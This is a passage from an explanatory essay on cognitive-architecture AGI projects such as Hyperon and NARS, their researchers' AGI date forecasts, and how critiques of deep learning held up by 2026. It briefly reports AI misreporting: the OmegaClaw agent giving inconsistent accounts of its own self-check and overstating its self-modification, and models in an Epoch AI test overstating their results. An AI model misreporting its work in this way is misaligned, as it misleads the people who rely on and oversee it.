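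The project's *What exactly is the Hyperon AGI Framework Alpha 1?* calls Hyperon Alpha 1 its first public release. The release consists of MeTTa and a faster Atomspace. In DL News' *SingularityNET CEO on the ASI Alliance and the future of decentralised AGI*, Goertzel explains that the MORK component lets many processes use the Atomspace quickly and at the same time, while the Distributed Atomspace spreads it over many computers. By addressing the old problems with speed and scale, these improvements make Goertzel's theory easier to test, but they aren't evidence for it.

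The most visible product so far is OmegaClaw, an agent that combines language models with Hyperon. Its control loop takes only about 200 lines of MeTTa, according to *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*. The language model handles the conversation and determines when to call a reasoning engine, either OpenCog's probabilistic logic or Wang's logic from NARS, so OmegaClaw partly reunites the two projects.

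### Has anyone demonstrated the synergy?

In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel describes an exchange with an OmegaClaw agent called Max Botnick. With the help of several language models, he had produced a 30-page mathematical paper on when honesty is the best policy for an intelligent system, and he gave it to the agent. The agent objected that a system can't correct self-deceptions it can't detect. As evidence, it cited an earlier check that found five of its seven beliefs about itself were inflated. Goertzel accepted the objection and revised the paper.

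This is an interesting anecdote, but it isn't much of a test. Goertzel doesn't compare the agent with the same language models working without the Atomspace, and he describes the symbolic layer as thin. The agent also gave inconsistent accounts of the earlier check. It wrote in one message that a colleague's challenge had exposed all five inflated beliefs, but in a later one that the colleague had caught only two out of seven. According to the post's subtitle, the agent reprogrammed itself, but when Goertzel asked a few days later, it replied that it had built new code for checking its beliefs and wasn't yet running it in its main loop.

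Better evidence that combining different methods can help comes from outside the project. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) presents AlexNot, a program inspired partly by global workspace theory. It uses evolutionary search, without neural networks, to solve the reasoning puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public puzzles. Combined with a neural system that had won the previous year's contest, it scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. Case and Danger report that the combination did better than either system alone.

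These figures come from different sets of puzzles, so the difference between them doesn't give the exact size of the gain. The two solvers weren't built to exchange unfinished work, but combining them can improve results simply because they fail on different puzzles. That fits Goertzel's definition of synergy, but it doesn't involve one component helping another that is stuck partway through a problem, which is how he expects to overcome combinatorial explosion.

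After the AGI-26 conference in 2026, Goertzel proposed a much more direct test in *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*. Researchers would run an agent with none of the new methods, with each one alone, and with every combination. Suppose the basic agent solves 40 tasks out of 100, 45 with probabilistic logic added, and 50 with attention allocation added instead. If the two gains add up, an agent with both methods should solve 55. A score of 70 would be evidence of synergy, and a score below 55 would mean that the methods interfere with each other.

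Goertzel's team had not yet run this experiment because it had no agreed set of tasks for it. He acknowledged that the mechanisms "might fail to synergize". He also thinks that twenty mechanisms together might produce a jump in ability that any nineteen of them would not. A defender could use this to explain away a disappointing result from a smaller combination. But he expects any worthwhile component to improve some measurable ability as soon as the developers add it, and a fairly small experiment could show that to be wrong.

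## When did these researchers expect general intelligence to arrive?

Few builders of cognitive architectures named a year for general intelligence. Those who did predicted different things, and some added a condition, usually about money or effort. Judging the forecasts fairly therefore depends on their exact wording, and some of the most famous were narrower than people remember.

### Four predictions for 1967

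On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon gave a banquet speech in Pittsburgh to the Operations Research Society of America, whose members used mathematics to help organisations make decisions. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) presents the speech as his joint work with Newell.

Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints much of it. Simon told the audience that their methods worked mainly on well-structured problems, which someone can state in numbers and solve with a known procedure. Most of what executives decide isn't like that. A manager who drafts a sick-leave policy is looking for words, and nobody has a formula for the quality of a school system. Simon believed that programs such as the Logic Theorist had begun to show how computers could handle problems of this kind with rules of thumb. He thought programmers could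 now give intuition, insight and learning to any large, fast computer. He then made four predictions, all for the next ten years:

| Prediction for 1967 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competing | Missed. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | Missed by decades |
| A computer will write music that critics credit with considerable aesthetic value | Too vague to score |
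| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or statements about the characteristics of programs | Missed |

Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, reviewed the predictions a few months after the chess match. Sullivan thought the match arguably counted, because most people regarded Kasparov as the best player in the world, even though it wasn't for an official title. For the theorem, the closest case Sullivan could think of was the Robbins problem, a question from the 1930s that a program at Argonne National Laboratory had solved in 1996. A person had posed the question, so the program proved a theorem but didn't discover one. By 2026, AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

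Whether the music prediction came true depends on how many critics have to approve. A computer at the University of Illinois was already composing in 1957, and Simon had heard from a "competent judge" that the results were aesthetically interesting, so on a generous reading the prediction had nearly come true when he made it.

Sullivan found the prediction about psychology hard to assess because the field is so diverse. But Newell's 1972 paper on twenty questions is fairly clear evidence that it failed. Five years after the deadline, he was still urging psychologists to replace their flow diagrams with programs that could perform the task. He would hardly have needed to if most theories were already programs. Computer models, including ACT-R and Soar, did become influential in psychology later.

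None of these four predictions was about general intelligence. Simon did say that machines would be able to handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future", but he gave no year, so it is a mistake to say that he and Newell predicted general intelligence by 1967. They predicted four achievements that they took to be signs of it, and the machine that later fulfilled the chess prediction could do little besides play chess.

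They based their dates on how fast the research was moving, although Simon warned that examples of successful programs were "still very few". The mathematician Richard Bellman attacked the predictions almost immediately. In *Letter to the Editor*, Simon and Newell (1958) summarised his charges, that the predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist, and answered each in turn. Bellman was right that the predictions were incorrect, at least about the dates.

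### Simon's forecasts for 1985

Simon's best-known forecast was much broader. He wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon* attributes the sentence to *The shape of automation for men and management* (Simon, 1965), puts the deadline at 1985 and scores the forecast as wrong. The American Interest's *Lessons from the first automation crisis* (2020) dates the same words to 1956, which would make the deadline 1976, but the forecast was wrong by either date. "Any work" is a harder standard than general intelligence because it includes manual jobs, many of which machines still cannot do in 2026.

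Simon's earlier forecast for 1985 was much better. In 1960 a book's editors asked him whether machines would manage the corporation of the future. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) quotes his reply that people kept their greatest comparative advantage in flexible problem solving, in the flexible use of hands and senses, and in walking over rough ground to wherever these were needed. Comparative advantage is relative, so even if a machine did every job better than a person, it could still pay to give people the jobs where the machine's lead was smallest. The essay therefore doesn't strictly contradict his later forecast, but it describes an economy in which people still have plenty to do. Langlois found that its predictions held up remarkably well.

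By 1983, Simon's predicted date was two years away. Staples (1983), in *Computer Intelligence*, reports a talk in which Simon saw "no discernible limits" to what people could program computers to do, but set no new date. He thought people had oversold robotics a little in the short run, because robots could not yet pick out objects in an ordinary room or handle an egg safely. He also expected computers to spread much faster in office work than in manual work, because a college professor's work had proved easier to automate than a bulldozer operator's. He gave no year for this, but the order he predicted looks right today, since language models can do a great deal of office work while robots still struggle with many physical jobs.

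### Goals without a deadline

Newell put his name to the predictions of 1958, but his later work on architectures set out conditions for success instead of dates. His lists of what a mind's architecture must do contain no timetable, and neither does the test that Anderson and Lebiere (2003) drew from them in *The Newell Test for a theory of cognition*. A theory could keep improving its grades on that test for a century without failing. This is reasonable for ACT-R, since Anderson had not promised a general intelligence.

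The lack of a deadline matters more for Soar. Its designers bet on it in 1983 as a route to general intelligence but gave no date for success, and their 1986 paper gave no year either. In May 2026, *AI Agents to Model Human Cognition with John Laird*, an episode of the podcast *Machine Learning: How Did We Get Here?*, introduced Laird as someone who had spent 40 years on that same aim. Soar's designers missed no deadline, since they never set one, but four decades is long enough for the lack of success to count as some evidence about the route, especially as Laird himself thinks that something essential is missing from Soar.

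Stan Franklin, who built LIDA, was also cautious when the blogger Alexander Kruel emailed him questions about the risks of AI, none of which asked for a date. Franklin suspected that general intelligence wasn't close enough for anyone to be overly concerned yet, though he thought that day might well come. He saw essentially no chance that a human-level system could make itself massively superhuman within hours or days, because it would need a long period of development. He asked Kruel to warn readers that his answers were half-baked and off the top of his head.

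### Wang's estimate and the Kruel interviews

Kruel began his interviews in 2011. In the later questionnaire, which *Interview series on risks from AI* reproduces, he asked for the years by which there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, assuming that no catastrophe stopped progress.

Pei Wang, the designer of NARS, answered 2020, 2030 and 2050 in *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*, but he redefined "roughly as good as humans" to mean a system that processes information on roughly the same principles as people, even if its behaviour and capability are different. He expected differences because a machine would have a different body, experience and motives.

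This makes his forecast very hard to score. Kruel asked what a system could do, which outsiders can test, but Wang answered in terms of how it works. A program could meet his definition while being much worse than people at engineering, or fail it despite beating every engineer. If someone announces a general intelligence in 2030, Wang's date will be right only if the machine also follows the principles he has in mind. His even-odds year is still four years away, and we can't conclude much from the passing of 2020, since he gave that year only a 10% chance.

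Other experts in the same interview gave very different answers. J. Storrs Hall, an independent scientist, gave 2020, 2030 and 2040. Paul Cohen of the University of Arizona declined to give any years. He said sixty years of AI had shown that "generality is hard, specialization is easy". He saw little reason to think people even wanted complete, autonomous machine scientists, and expected a few more decades of assistants that would do parts of the work.

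AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, a page from a project that collects AI forecasts, counts 37 interviewees, of whom 20 gave all three years. Their median answers were 2025, 2035 and 2070. The interviewees included many people besides AGI researchers, so the medians don't represent the views of those who build cognitive architectures. On Kruel's definition, the median year now looks cautious for mathematics and programming, which the strongest models of 2026 do at a level few professionals reach. It is harder to say the same of science and engineering as a whole.

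### Ben Goertzel's moving date

Goertzel has given more dates than anyone else in this field, which at least makes it possible to check him.

| Source of the date | Human-level AI expected | Condition | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk in 2006 | Within ten years, so by 2016 | "If we really tried" | Did not arrive |
| Talk in 2009 | Seven years left, so again 2016 | The same | Did not arrive |
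| OpenCog roadmap | 2019–2021 | Adequate funding, according to a developer | Missed |
| Conference in 2018 | In less than ten years, so by 2028 | None stated | Open |
| Conference in 2024 | In three to eight years, most likely 2029 or 2030 | None stated | Open |

Goertzel's 2006 talk was titled "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". The singularity here is the point at which AI reaches human-level intelligence and then exceeds it. According to The New Atlantis (2009), Goertzel joked in a follow-up talk at that year's Singularity Summit that he had only seven years left. He then recalled that the forecast depended on really trying, and closed by asking for money and C++ programmers.

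Goertzel never specified how much effort his ten-year prediction required, so no failure could count against it. When 2016 passed without general intelligence, a supporter could answer that nobody had really tried, and Goertzel's team was certainly small and short of funds.

The OpenCog roadmap gave a more definite date. A critic in an online argument quoted one of its milestones as "2019-2021: Full-On Human Level AGI", and thought it extraordinary to claim that anyone could build an AGI within a decade. One of the project's developers in Hong Kong replied that the design needed no major new conceptual breakthroughs, but conceded that no one could realistically estimate the exact number of years. He thought it unlikely to take more than about 20 with adequate funding. The milestone dates passed without human-level AGI.

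At a 2018 conference on human-level AI in Prague, Goertzel predicted that it would arrive in less than ten years. World Economic Forum's *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans* also reports that speakers suggested dates on the last day, mostly for fun. Goertzel chose 8 December 2026, his 60th birthday, and promised to delay the event until then so he could have a great party. That birthday is now a few days away, but the date was a joke and shouldn't be judged as a forecast. His serious prediction has until 2028.

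At a 2024 summit in Panama, Goertzel found it plausible that human-level AGI would arrive in three to eight years. Al-Sibai, in *Artificial Superintelligence Could Arrive by 2027, Scientist Predicts*, reports that he thought 2029 or 2030 most likely and 2027 possible. The title refers to a stronger claim, that a human-level system could improve itself into a radically superhuman one within a few more years. Goertzel also said that nobody had solid knowledge of when any of this would happen.

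Between 2006 and 2024, his expected date moved from 2016 to about 2029 or 2030, a delay of 13 or 14 years over a period of 18. The wait he predicted therefore shrank, though slowly, from ten years to about five or six. Part of his later confidence may have come from other people's progress on language models.

### The AGI-09 survey

Goertzel also surveyed 21 people at the AGI-09 conference in Washington in March 2009, with Seth Baum and Ted Goertzel. *How Long Till Human-Level AI* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that eleven worked or studied at universities. Most of the other ten led or did research at companies and independent organisations, and one was a patent attorney. All but four respondents were doing AI research.

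The respondents estimated when AI would pass the Turing test (hold a conversation well enough to be taken for a person), solve problems as well as a third-grade pupil (aged eight or nine), do Nobel-quality science, and go beyond the human level. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median estimates for passing the Turing test were a 10% chance by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

| Milestone | State of things in December 2026 |
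|---|---|
| Third-grade problems | Met for school tests. Language models pass them easily |
| Turing test | Met in short conversations by 2025. An hour-long version is a harder test |
| Nobel-quality science | Arguably met in mathematics, harder to judge in the experimental sciences |
| Superhuman intelligence | Open. Models beat experts at many tasks but not at everything |

The length of the conversation matters. When some respondents asked which version of the Turing test the organisers meant, they were told to think of one lasting an hour, because a chatbot might trick its way through five minutes. Even so, people have disagreed for decades about what counts as passing. Simon said in 1983 that a program imitating a paranoid patient had essentially passed. By the five-minute standard, AI arrived about 15 years before 2040, the year by which the median respondent gave it a 50% chance of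 arriving. That estimate allows for an earlier arrival, so it isn't refuted, but the result is strange because most people would have expected a group of enthusiasts to predict too early a date.

The respondents disagreed about the order of the first three milestones. One thought that Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine would have to hide its mental superiority to pass the test. Another thought that it would have to fake "a lot of human idiosyncrasies", such as irrationality and emotion. Both seem to have imagined a mind unlike ours that would have to learn to act human. Language models learn by predicting text that people wrote, so they could imitate people long before they could do serious science.

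A third respondent did much better, suggesting that the third-grade milestone might come first "by advances in natural language processing", without anyone having built an AI as intelligent as a child. That is close to what happened. The response also shows a weakness in the survey, since the milestone could refer to either passing a school exam or having a child's intelligence, which are different achievements.

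The organisers then asked about the effect of spending $100 billion a year on AGI research, though a typing error changed this to $1 billion on some forms. The estimates moved by only a few years. Several respondents thought that so much money would slow progress, because scholars would turn to fundraising and administration. Others wanted theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated people, or pointed to Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, a well-funded effort that followed a single approach and failed. Goertzel and colleagues took these doubts to be sincere because the respondents themselves would have received the money.

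This is hard to reconcile with the condition Goertzel attached to his date. If enormous funding would bring AGI only a few years closer, a lack of funding can't explain much of the delay since 2016. He might answer that his project needed only modest support and didn't get it, which would fit with the views of several respondents who wanted moderate sums spread over many groups. The respondents seem to have been wrong about money, given how much companies have spent on today's language models.

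Finally, the organisers listed technical approaches that might lead to AGI, among them neural networks, probability theory, evolutionary learning and a large hand-coded knowledge base. No single approach had strong support from more than a few people, although probability theory did best. There was strong agreement that combining a wide range of approaches would work better than concentrating on one. This was OpenCog's plan, and a natural view at a conference where many people were working on such designs.

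### Were they more optimistic than other researchers?

The AGI-09 respondents were experts, but AI Impacts says they were probably also "highly selected for being optimistic", since people who think general intelligence is centuries away seldom devote their careers to building it. Selection also affects what gets published. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* gives a reason to expect public predictions to be early, which is that people don't tend to write books about exciting things that won't happen for a while. A quick comparison with surveys of similar groups found a small difference in that direction.

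Polls from 2006 and 2018 seem to show a large gap between AGI researchers and everyone else, but they can't separate the effect of who answered from the effect of the question. In 2006, at a conference for the 50th anniversary of AI, a handpicked group of academics, mostly not working on AGI, were asked when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Goertzel and colleagues report that 41% said more than 50 years and another 41% said never. At the 2018 Prague conference, 37% expected human-level AI within ten years and only 2% thought it would never exist. SingularityNET, Goertzel's company, helped to run the 2018 poll. The 2006 question also set an unusually strict requirement by asking about *every* aspect of human intelligence.

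Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, made a better comparison because they put the same question to four groups. They asked in 2012 and 2013 about high-level machine intelligence, which they defined as the ability to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* gives the median answers by group:

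| Group | People contacted | Share who replied | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conferences, 2012 | 111 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Conference on philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 100 | 29% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

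The AGI group and the most cited authors in the field gave the same year for a 50% chance of general intelligence. That was only eight years earlier than the year given by the theorists, who tend to doubt that progress will be easy. The groups differed more on the year for a 90% chance, which the AGI researchers put at 2065, ten years earlier than the most cited authors and 28 years earlier than the Greek association. On this evidence, the AGI researchers weren't much more optimistic than the others about an early arrival, but they were more confident that it wouldn't be very late.

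That is a smaller selection effect than one might expect, though the other groups may have been self-selected too. Fewer than a third of the most cited authors and only a tenth of the Greek association replied, and people who find the whole question foolish are more likely to ignore the email. The response rates also affect the overall result. Müller and Bostrom report even odds around 2040–2050 for all the groups combined, but by these figures the AGI group supplied more than two in five of the answers. The range therefore partly reflects the views of people who were trying to build AGI, rather than those of AI experts in general.

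Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected dated predictions and compared them. In an email reproduced in the blog post *When will AI reach human-level intelligence* (2012), Armstrong wrote that forecasters favored dates 15 to 25 years ahead. He found no evidence that recent experts differed from non-experts, or from people whose earlier predictions had failed. He and Sotala argued that experts had little chance to become skilled at these forecasts, because someone who predicts AI in 20 years finds out only once, probably near retirement, whether the prediction was right, while a weather forecaster finds out the next day and can adjust.

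Simon's estimate of 20 years fits the pattern exactly, and Wang's even-odds year was also less than 20 years away when he gave it. The AGI-09 and AGI-12 groups gave somewhat longer estimates, of 31 and 28 years. Goertzel is the exception, because his dates have nearly always been ten years away or less. An estimate of about 20 years may reflect the length of a career more than anything about AI, though it could still turn out to be right.

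Selection is therefore a reason to give these forecasts less weight, but not to assume that the true dates are later. The AGI-09 respondents were as likely as any group to be overoptimistic, yet their median year for the Turing test now looks too late. The academics who answered "never" in 2006 were also selected, both by the organisers and by their training in a field that had grown wary of large promises. They may well prove to be further from the truth than the AGI-09 respondents.

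### Right date, wrong route

If an agent built around a language model reached human-level intelligence in 2029, the date Goertzel gave in 2024 would be correct, but his 2023 claim that no system centred on such models would reach that level would be false. It would be odd to treat him as vindicated, because he had rejected the approach that made the date come true.

When Goertzel made his 2018 forecast, he said that AI needed no fundamentally new algorithms and that researchers only had to connect existing ones in different ways. The transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, dates from 2017. If a descendant of it became generally intelligent by 2028, Goertzel could fairly point out that the core algorithm had existed when he made the forecast. But he expected a system that connected many different algorithms, and most of the progress since then has come from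 training one kind of network on more data with more computing power.

As a group, the AGI-09 respondents gave even odds of a machine passing the Turing test by 2040, and they strongly preferred integrative designs as the way to build general intelligence. Machines that can hold a convincing conversation arrived well before 2040, and they were built with neural networks, an approach on the organisers' list that only a few respondents had strongly supported. The respondents' date estimate is compatible with what happened, but it doesn't support their view of how to build general intelligence.

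## What did they say deep learning could not do, and were they right?

Few of the AGI-09 respondents had much confidence in neural networks, and several people who built or favoured cognitive architectures later said what they thought these networks would never do. Most of their objections were to deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks used to build today's language models.

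These claims are easier to check than predicted dates for general intelligence, but scoring them fairly depends on what each critic meant. If a critic says that a neural network can't multiply large numbers, a network that uses a calculator doesn't prove them wrong. The claim that the network will fail even with a calculator is much bolder. And a critic who says that larger networks won't reason any better hasn't ruled out that a new training method might help.

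### Objections to the networks of the 2010s

Goertzel (2015), in *Are There Deep Reasons Underlying the Pathologies of Today’s Deep Learning Algorithms?*, discussed two failures of image-recognition networks. The networks sometimes classified random noise, with great confidence, as a familiar kind of object, and tiny changes to a picture they had classified correctly could make them misclassify it. He suspected that both failures came from how the networks represented images internally, and that the same flaw would make the networks hard to combine with other methods in a larger AGI design. He proposed a network whose internal states matched the structure of a scene, so that a face, for instance, would be represented as eyes, a nose and a mouth in a certain arrangement.

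The failures have lasted. According to the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, tiny changes still fool image models, and a slight rewording can make a language model fail again on a prompt that developers have already fixed. The prediction about combining networks with other methods was only partly true. Language models now work with search engines, calculators and proof checkers, and Goertzel's own OmegaClaw connects them to two logic engines. The parts exchange text or code, so nobody has to read the network's internal states. Goertzel had a closer connection in mind, and his team did find that hard to build. On the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Ben Goertzel*, 2020), he called the team's attempts to link deep networks with OpenCog's graph clunky, though he mostly blamed the software.

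In *Deep neural networks can't make AGI*, a talk at the 2016 AGI conference, Brandon Rohrer said that people can plan, switch context, generalise and adapt, and that deep networks can't. Networks that played Atari games picked each action from what was on the screen at that moment, which made them far better than people at some games and awful at those that needed a series of actions. Programs that played Go and chess did plan ahead, but Rohrer pointed out that tree search did the planning.

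This was a fair description of 2016, but Rohrer's title turned it into a prediction. A language model can now write out a plan and follow it, and agents that use such models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The same model can switch from working on a contract to working on a computer program without retraining. Rohrer was therefore wrong that planning and switching context would be lasting limits. He had a better case on adaptation. He suggested letting a person and a machine each learn chess from ten games before they play each other. Today's models were trained on too much text about chess for that to be fair, so the test would need a newly invented game.

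Wang and Li (2016), in *Different Conceptions of Learning*, objected to the way networks learn. They described most machine learning as function approximation. A network is trained on examples of inputs with the right outputs, and then handles new inputs on the assumption that similar inputs have similar outputs. The mapping is fixed when training ends. NARS has no separate phases for learning and working. Each inference can change its beliefs and priorities, so it may later answer the same question differently. Wang and Li thought this kind of learning more general and flexible, though less predictable.

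They were right about the networks, and companies still generally leave a model's weights unchanged while people use it. But a fixed mapping has turned out to be less of a limit than it sounds, because a language model's input is the whole conversation so far. If a user explains the rules of a new card game in one message, the model can apply them in the next without any change to its weights. It can also write notes and read them later. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, reports that Schuurmans showed an existing language model with a read-write memory could imitate a universal Turing machine, and so could in principle carry out any computation. That doesn't mean a model will learn everything it needs. Similarly, Wang's course notes for Temple University's *CIS 5603. Artificial Intelligence* say that some three-layer network can approximate any function, but that finding it is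 not easy.

Wang and Li's claim was partly true, because agents are still weak at retaining what they learn from experience. An agent that spends a day working out how a company's software fits together will have to start again next week unless it or its scaffold saved the results.

In 2017 Pat Langley warned that AI as a field might produce only "idiot savants". He said only "might", but the warning was wrong, since breadth was one of the first strengths of language models. Even Goertzel conceded in 2023 that their range was broad compared with any one person's, though he still called them "closed-scope" because he thought they could do only the kinds of task that people had already put on the internet. This breadth is hard to credit to the research Langley had called for, on how the parts of intelligence fit together, because the agent software of the time was, in Goertzel's view, extremely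 simplistic.

### Would larger networks understand anything?

Goertzel was bluntest on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2020, soon after GPT-3 appeared. He admitted that deep networks worked much better than he had expected, but said that current architectures "will never get you anywhere near AGI". He thought GPT-3 understood nothing. When Fridman asked about a future GPT-20, he replied that making the model bigger would not give it understanding, just as making a car faster would not get you to Mars.

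He had some evidence from his team's search for the rules of grammar inside a transformer. With labelled examples, they could train a program to work out a sentence's structure from the network's internal state, but the information was scattered across the network and looked nothing like rules. They did better when they used the network to estimate the probabilities of various sentences and had a symbolic program infer the rules from those estimates. He concluded that such networks recognise a large number of shallow patterns and form no abstract representation.

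By 2023 Goertzel was describing evidence against this. A network called OthelloGPT had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, with no description of the board, yet researchers could tell from its internal activity which squares held black or white pieces. Goertzel called this impressive, but thought a small board that the training games covered thoroughly was a poor guide to the real world.

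His claim about size cannot be tested, because he never said what a system would have to do to show understanding. He made a similar claim in 2023, when he doubted that gradual improvements would let models relate to their users in any genuine way. He thought they might get better at faking it, so any success could be counted as better faking.

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many disciplines. When Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025, the best score was 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 74.2% for a model with tools. This gain doesn't isolate the effect of size, since companies also changed how they trained their models. But models developed since GPT-3 in 2020 can now answer many questions that stump most experts.

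The prediction that current architectures would never get "anywhere near" general intelligence was false. The models of 2026 are still transformers, as GPT-3 was, and they do a great many cognitive tasks at a professional level. They are much weaker at lasting learning, which may keep them from general intelligence, but it would be strange to say that they are nowhere near it. He may yet be right that such networks will never get all the way.

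Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, sides with the architecture builders on this question. In The New York Times' *How to Rethink A.I.* (2025), he said he had been right about scaling, because adding data improves language models "only to a degree" and even very large ones don't fully understand the concepts they meet. The claim about data may well be true, and recent gains don't contradict it if most of them came from reinforcement learning and tools. But anyone who took the essay to mean that progress was about to stall would have been badly wrong about 2026.

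### Problems that nobody had solved

Two predictions from 2023 were much more specific. Soon after GPT-4 came out, Wang wrote in *Will ChatGPT and its successors be Artificial General Intelligence?* that such systems were "probably not useful for finding solutions to problems beyond the current human consensus". He explained that when a question goes beyond the training data, the network gives the statistically closest answer, which may have little to do with the question's meaning. He saw a sign of this in how ChatGPT handled logic. Anyone who can reason knows that if A is B and B is C, then A is C, whatever the letters stand for. But ChatGPT reasoned well about some subjects and badly about others, apparently depending on how much its training data covered them, so Wang thought it was only imitating people who reason.

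Goertzel found it intuitively clear that "no variation on transformers" would reach the human level in complex reasoning, by which he meant PhD-level research. At the time, the best systems with plugins scored no more than 36% on SciBench, a set of university science problems. He argued that errors multiply. If a model gets each step of a 50-step argument right 95% of the time, the chance that the whole argument is sound is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Even at 99% per step, it is about 61%.

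This calculation assumes that nothing catches the mistakes. If a checker spots nine out of ten, and the model redoes those steps until they pass, the first figure rises from 8% to about 77%. Goertzel himself described an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote small programs to verify its own answers, which raised its score on a set of mathematics problems from 54% to 84%. He thought such methods were promising for practical uses, but not for real work in science, economics or philosophy.

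In mathematics, both predictions failed completely. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, according to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem, open since the late 1970s, is whether the permanent of a matrix, a quantity defined much like the determinant, can be calculated with reasonably few additions and multiplications. All these proofs have versions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The models could not have been summarising a human consensus, because nobody knew the answers.

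The critics still have a case outside mathematics. The research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a neural-network training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but still did not fully solve the task. Both 2023 predictions covered science in general, so a failure like this counts in their favour, but Wang and Goertzel made no exception for mathematics, so the results there still refute the predictions.

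Smaller examples of failure went out of date quickly. At the AGI-23 conference in June 2023, the logician Selmer Bringsjord reported that GPT-4 could not find an integer *n* such that, if *n* is prime, every positive integer is prime. Any integer that isn't prime, such as 4, is a correct answer, because an "if" statement with a false condition is always true. Goertzel noted in the same paper that by September, GPT-4 with a tool for running code got it right.

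Wang (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations of Large Language Models in Reasoning*, acknowledged that a new version of a language model usually fixes some of the old failures, and looked for a limit that no new version could remove. He distinguished two things that people call rules. "Lightning is followed by thunder" is a piece of knowledge, which a system can learn, doubt and choose to apply. The step from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q" is built into a logical system like NARS and works automatically, whatever P and Q are. Wang argued that a language model can learn this step only as another piece of knowledge, so it may solve many reasoning problems, but its conclusions won't be dependably valid.

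This is a better argument than the one about human consensus, and models still make invalid inferences. The Lean proofs fit it quite well, since a program with built-in rules guarantees that they are valid. But OpenAI's models had already found the proof of local smoothing on 18 October, a day before they put it into Lean. People also regularly break the rules of logic in psychologists' experiments, as Wang's slides mention, so unreliable inference can't by itself rule out general intelligence. His claim is partly true about how the models work, but nobody has shown that it limits what they can eventually do.

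### Long tasks and false statements

In 2023 the best-known language-model agent was AutoGPT, which prompted GPT-4 to make a plan and then carry out each step. Goertzel thought language models could not pursue complex goals over time, and that crudely attaching a long-term memory would not be enough. He thought the memory would have to be integrated so deeply that the result would go well beyond the language models of the time.

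This was false for goals that a person sets. Besides the day-long software tasks, agents have worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents worked on it for 88 hours and produced a computer-checked proof that the equations can break down under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit for the method, but the agents still had to keep a very complex project going for days. Goertzel also observed that people's goals grow out of their lives and change as they develop. Agents still differ from people in this way, but that has not stopped them from finishing long tasks.

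Goertzel deserves credit for naming a milestone in advance. He and his colleagues had tried using language models to recommend music. When they asked for modern classical pieces "not by the great Steve Reich", one model's list included two of his. They got better results by having a model turn each request into tags for an ordinary music search engine. Goertzel wrote that if a system could build such an app itself, from a one-sentence request by someone making advertisements, it would be a step towards general intelligence in app design. He was unsure whether improved language models would manage it. The coding agents of 2026 can easily build an app of this size.

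Goertzel has so far been right about false statements. In one of his examples, ChatGPT was asked for references on the mathematics of lists and gave five plausible titles with links, all invented. He expected partial fixes, but thought a thorough solution would need a different architecture, with the comparison of ideas with reality built into its basic design. Epoch AI found that the models in its October 2026 test still overstated their results when they wrote them up, although they had run the experiments themselves.

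### Do today's agents count as hybrids?

A defender of the critics might reply that they were never refuted. The critics said neural networks would not be enough, and the systems that succeeded combine networks with tools, reinforcement learning and memory. On this view, AI companies built the hybrid that the critics had called for.

This works best for Rohrer, who said he knew of no general way to plan "using only deep neural networks". He counted tree search as separate from deep neural networks, so in 2016 he could have accepted a network with a search program as a hybrid.

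This argument works badly for Goertzel, because in 2023 he carefully defined the systems he was criticizing. They included language models combined with other software, such as the mathematics program Wolfram Alpha, as long as the language model did most of the coordinating. He had little doubt that tools would let GPT-4 do arithmetic beautifully, but he did not think they would bring it closer to human reasoning. He also made a good forecast of the changes AI companies would make over the next few years, including external memory and plans that use tools, but he described these as modest "tweaks" and contrasted them with a whole different way of doing AI.

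The critics had considered tools, memory and reinforcement learning, and had said in advance that these would not be enough. In 2023 Wang described reinforcement learning as the second stage of ChatGPT's training, so he had already allowed for it in his prediction about the human consensus. By 2025 he also included search among the methods that he thought could not give a language model real logic.

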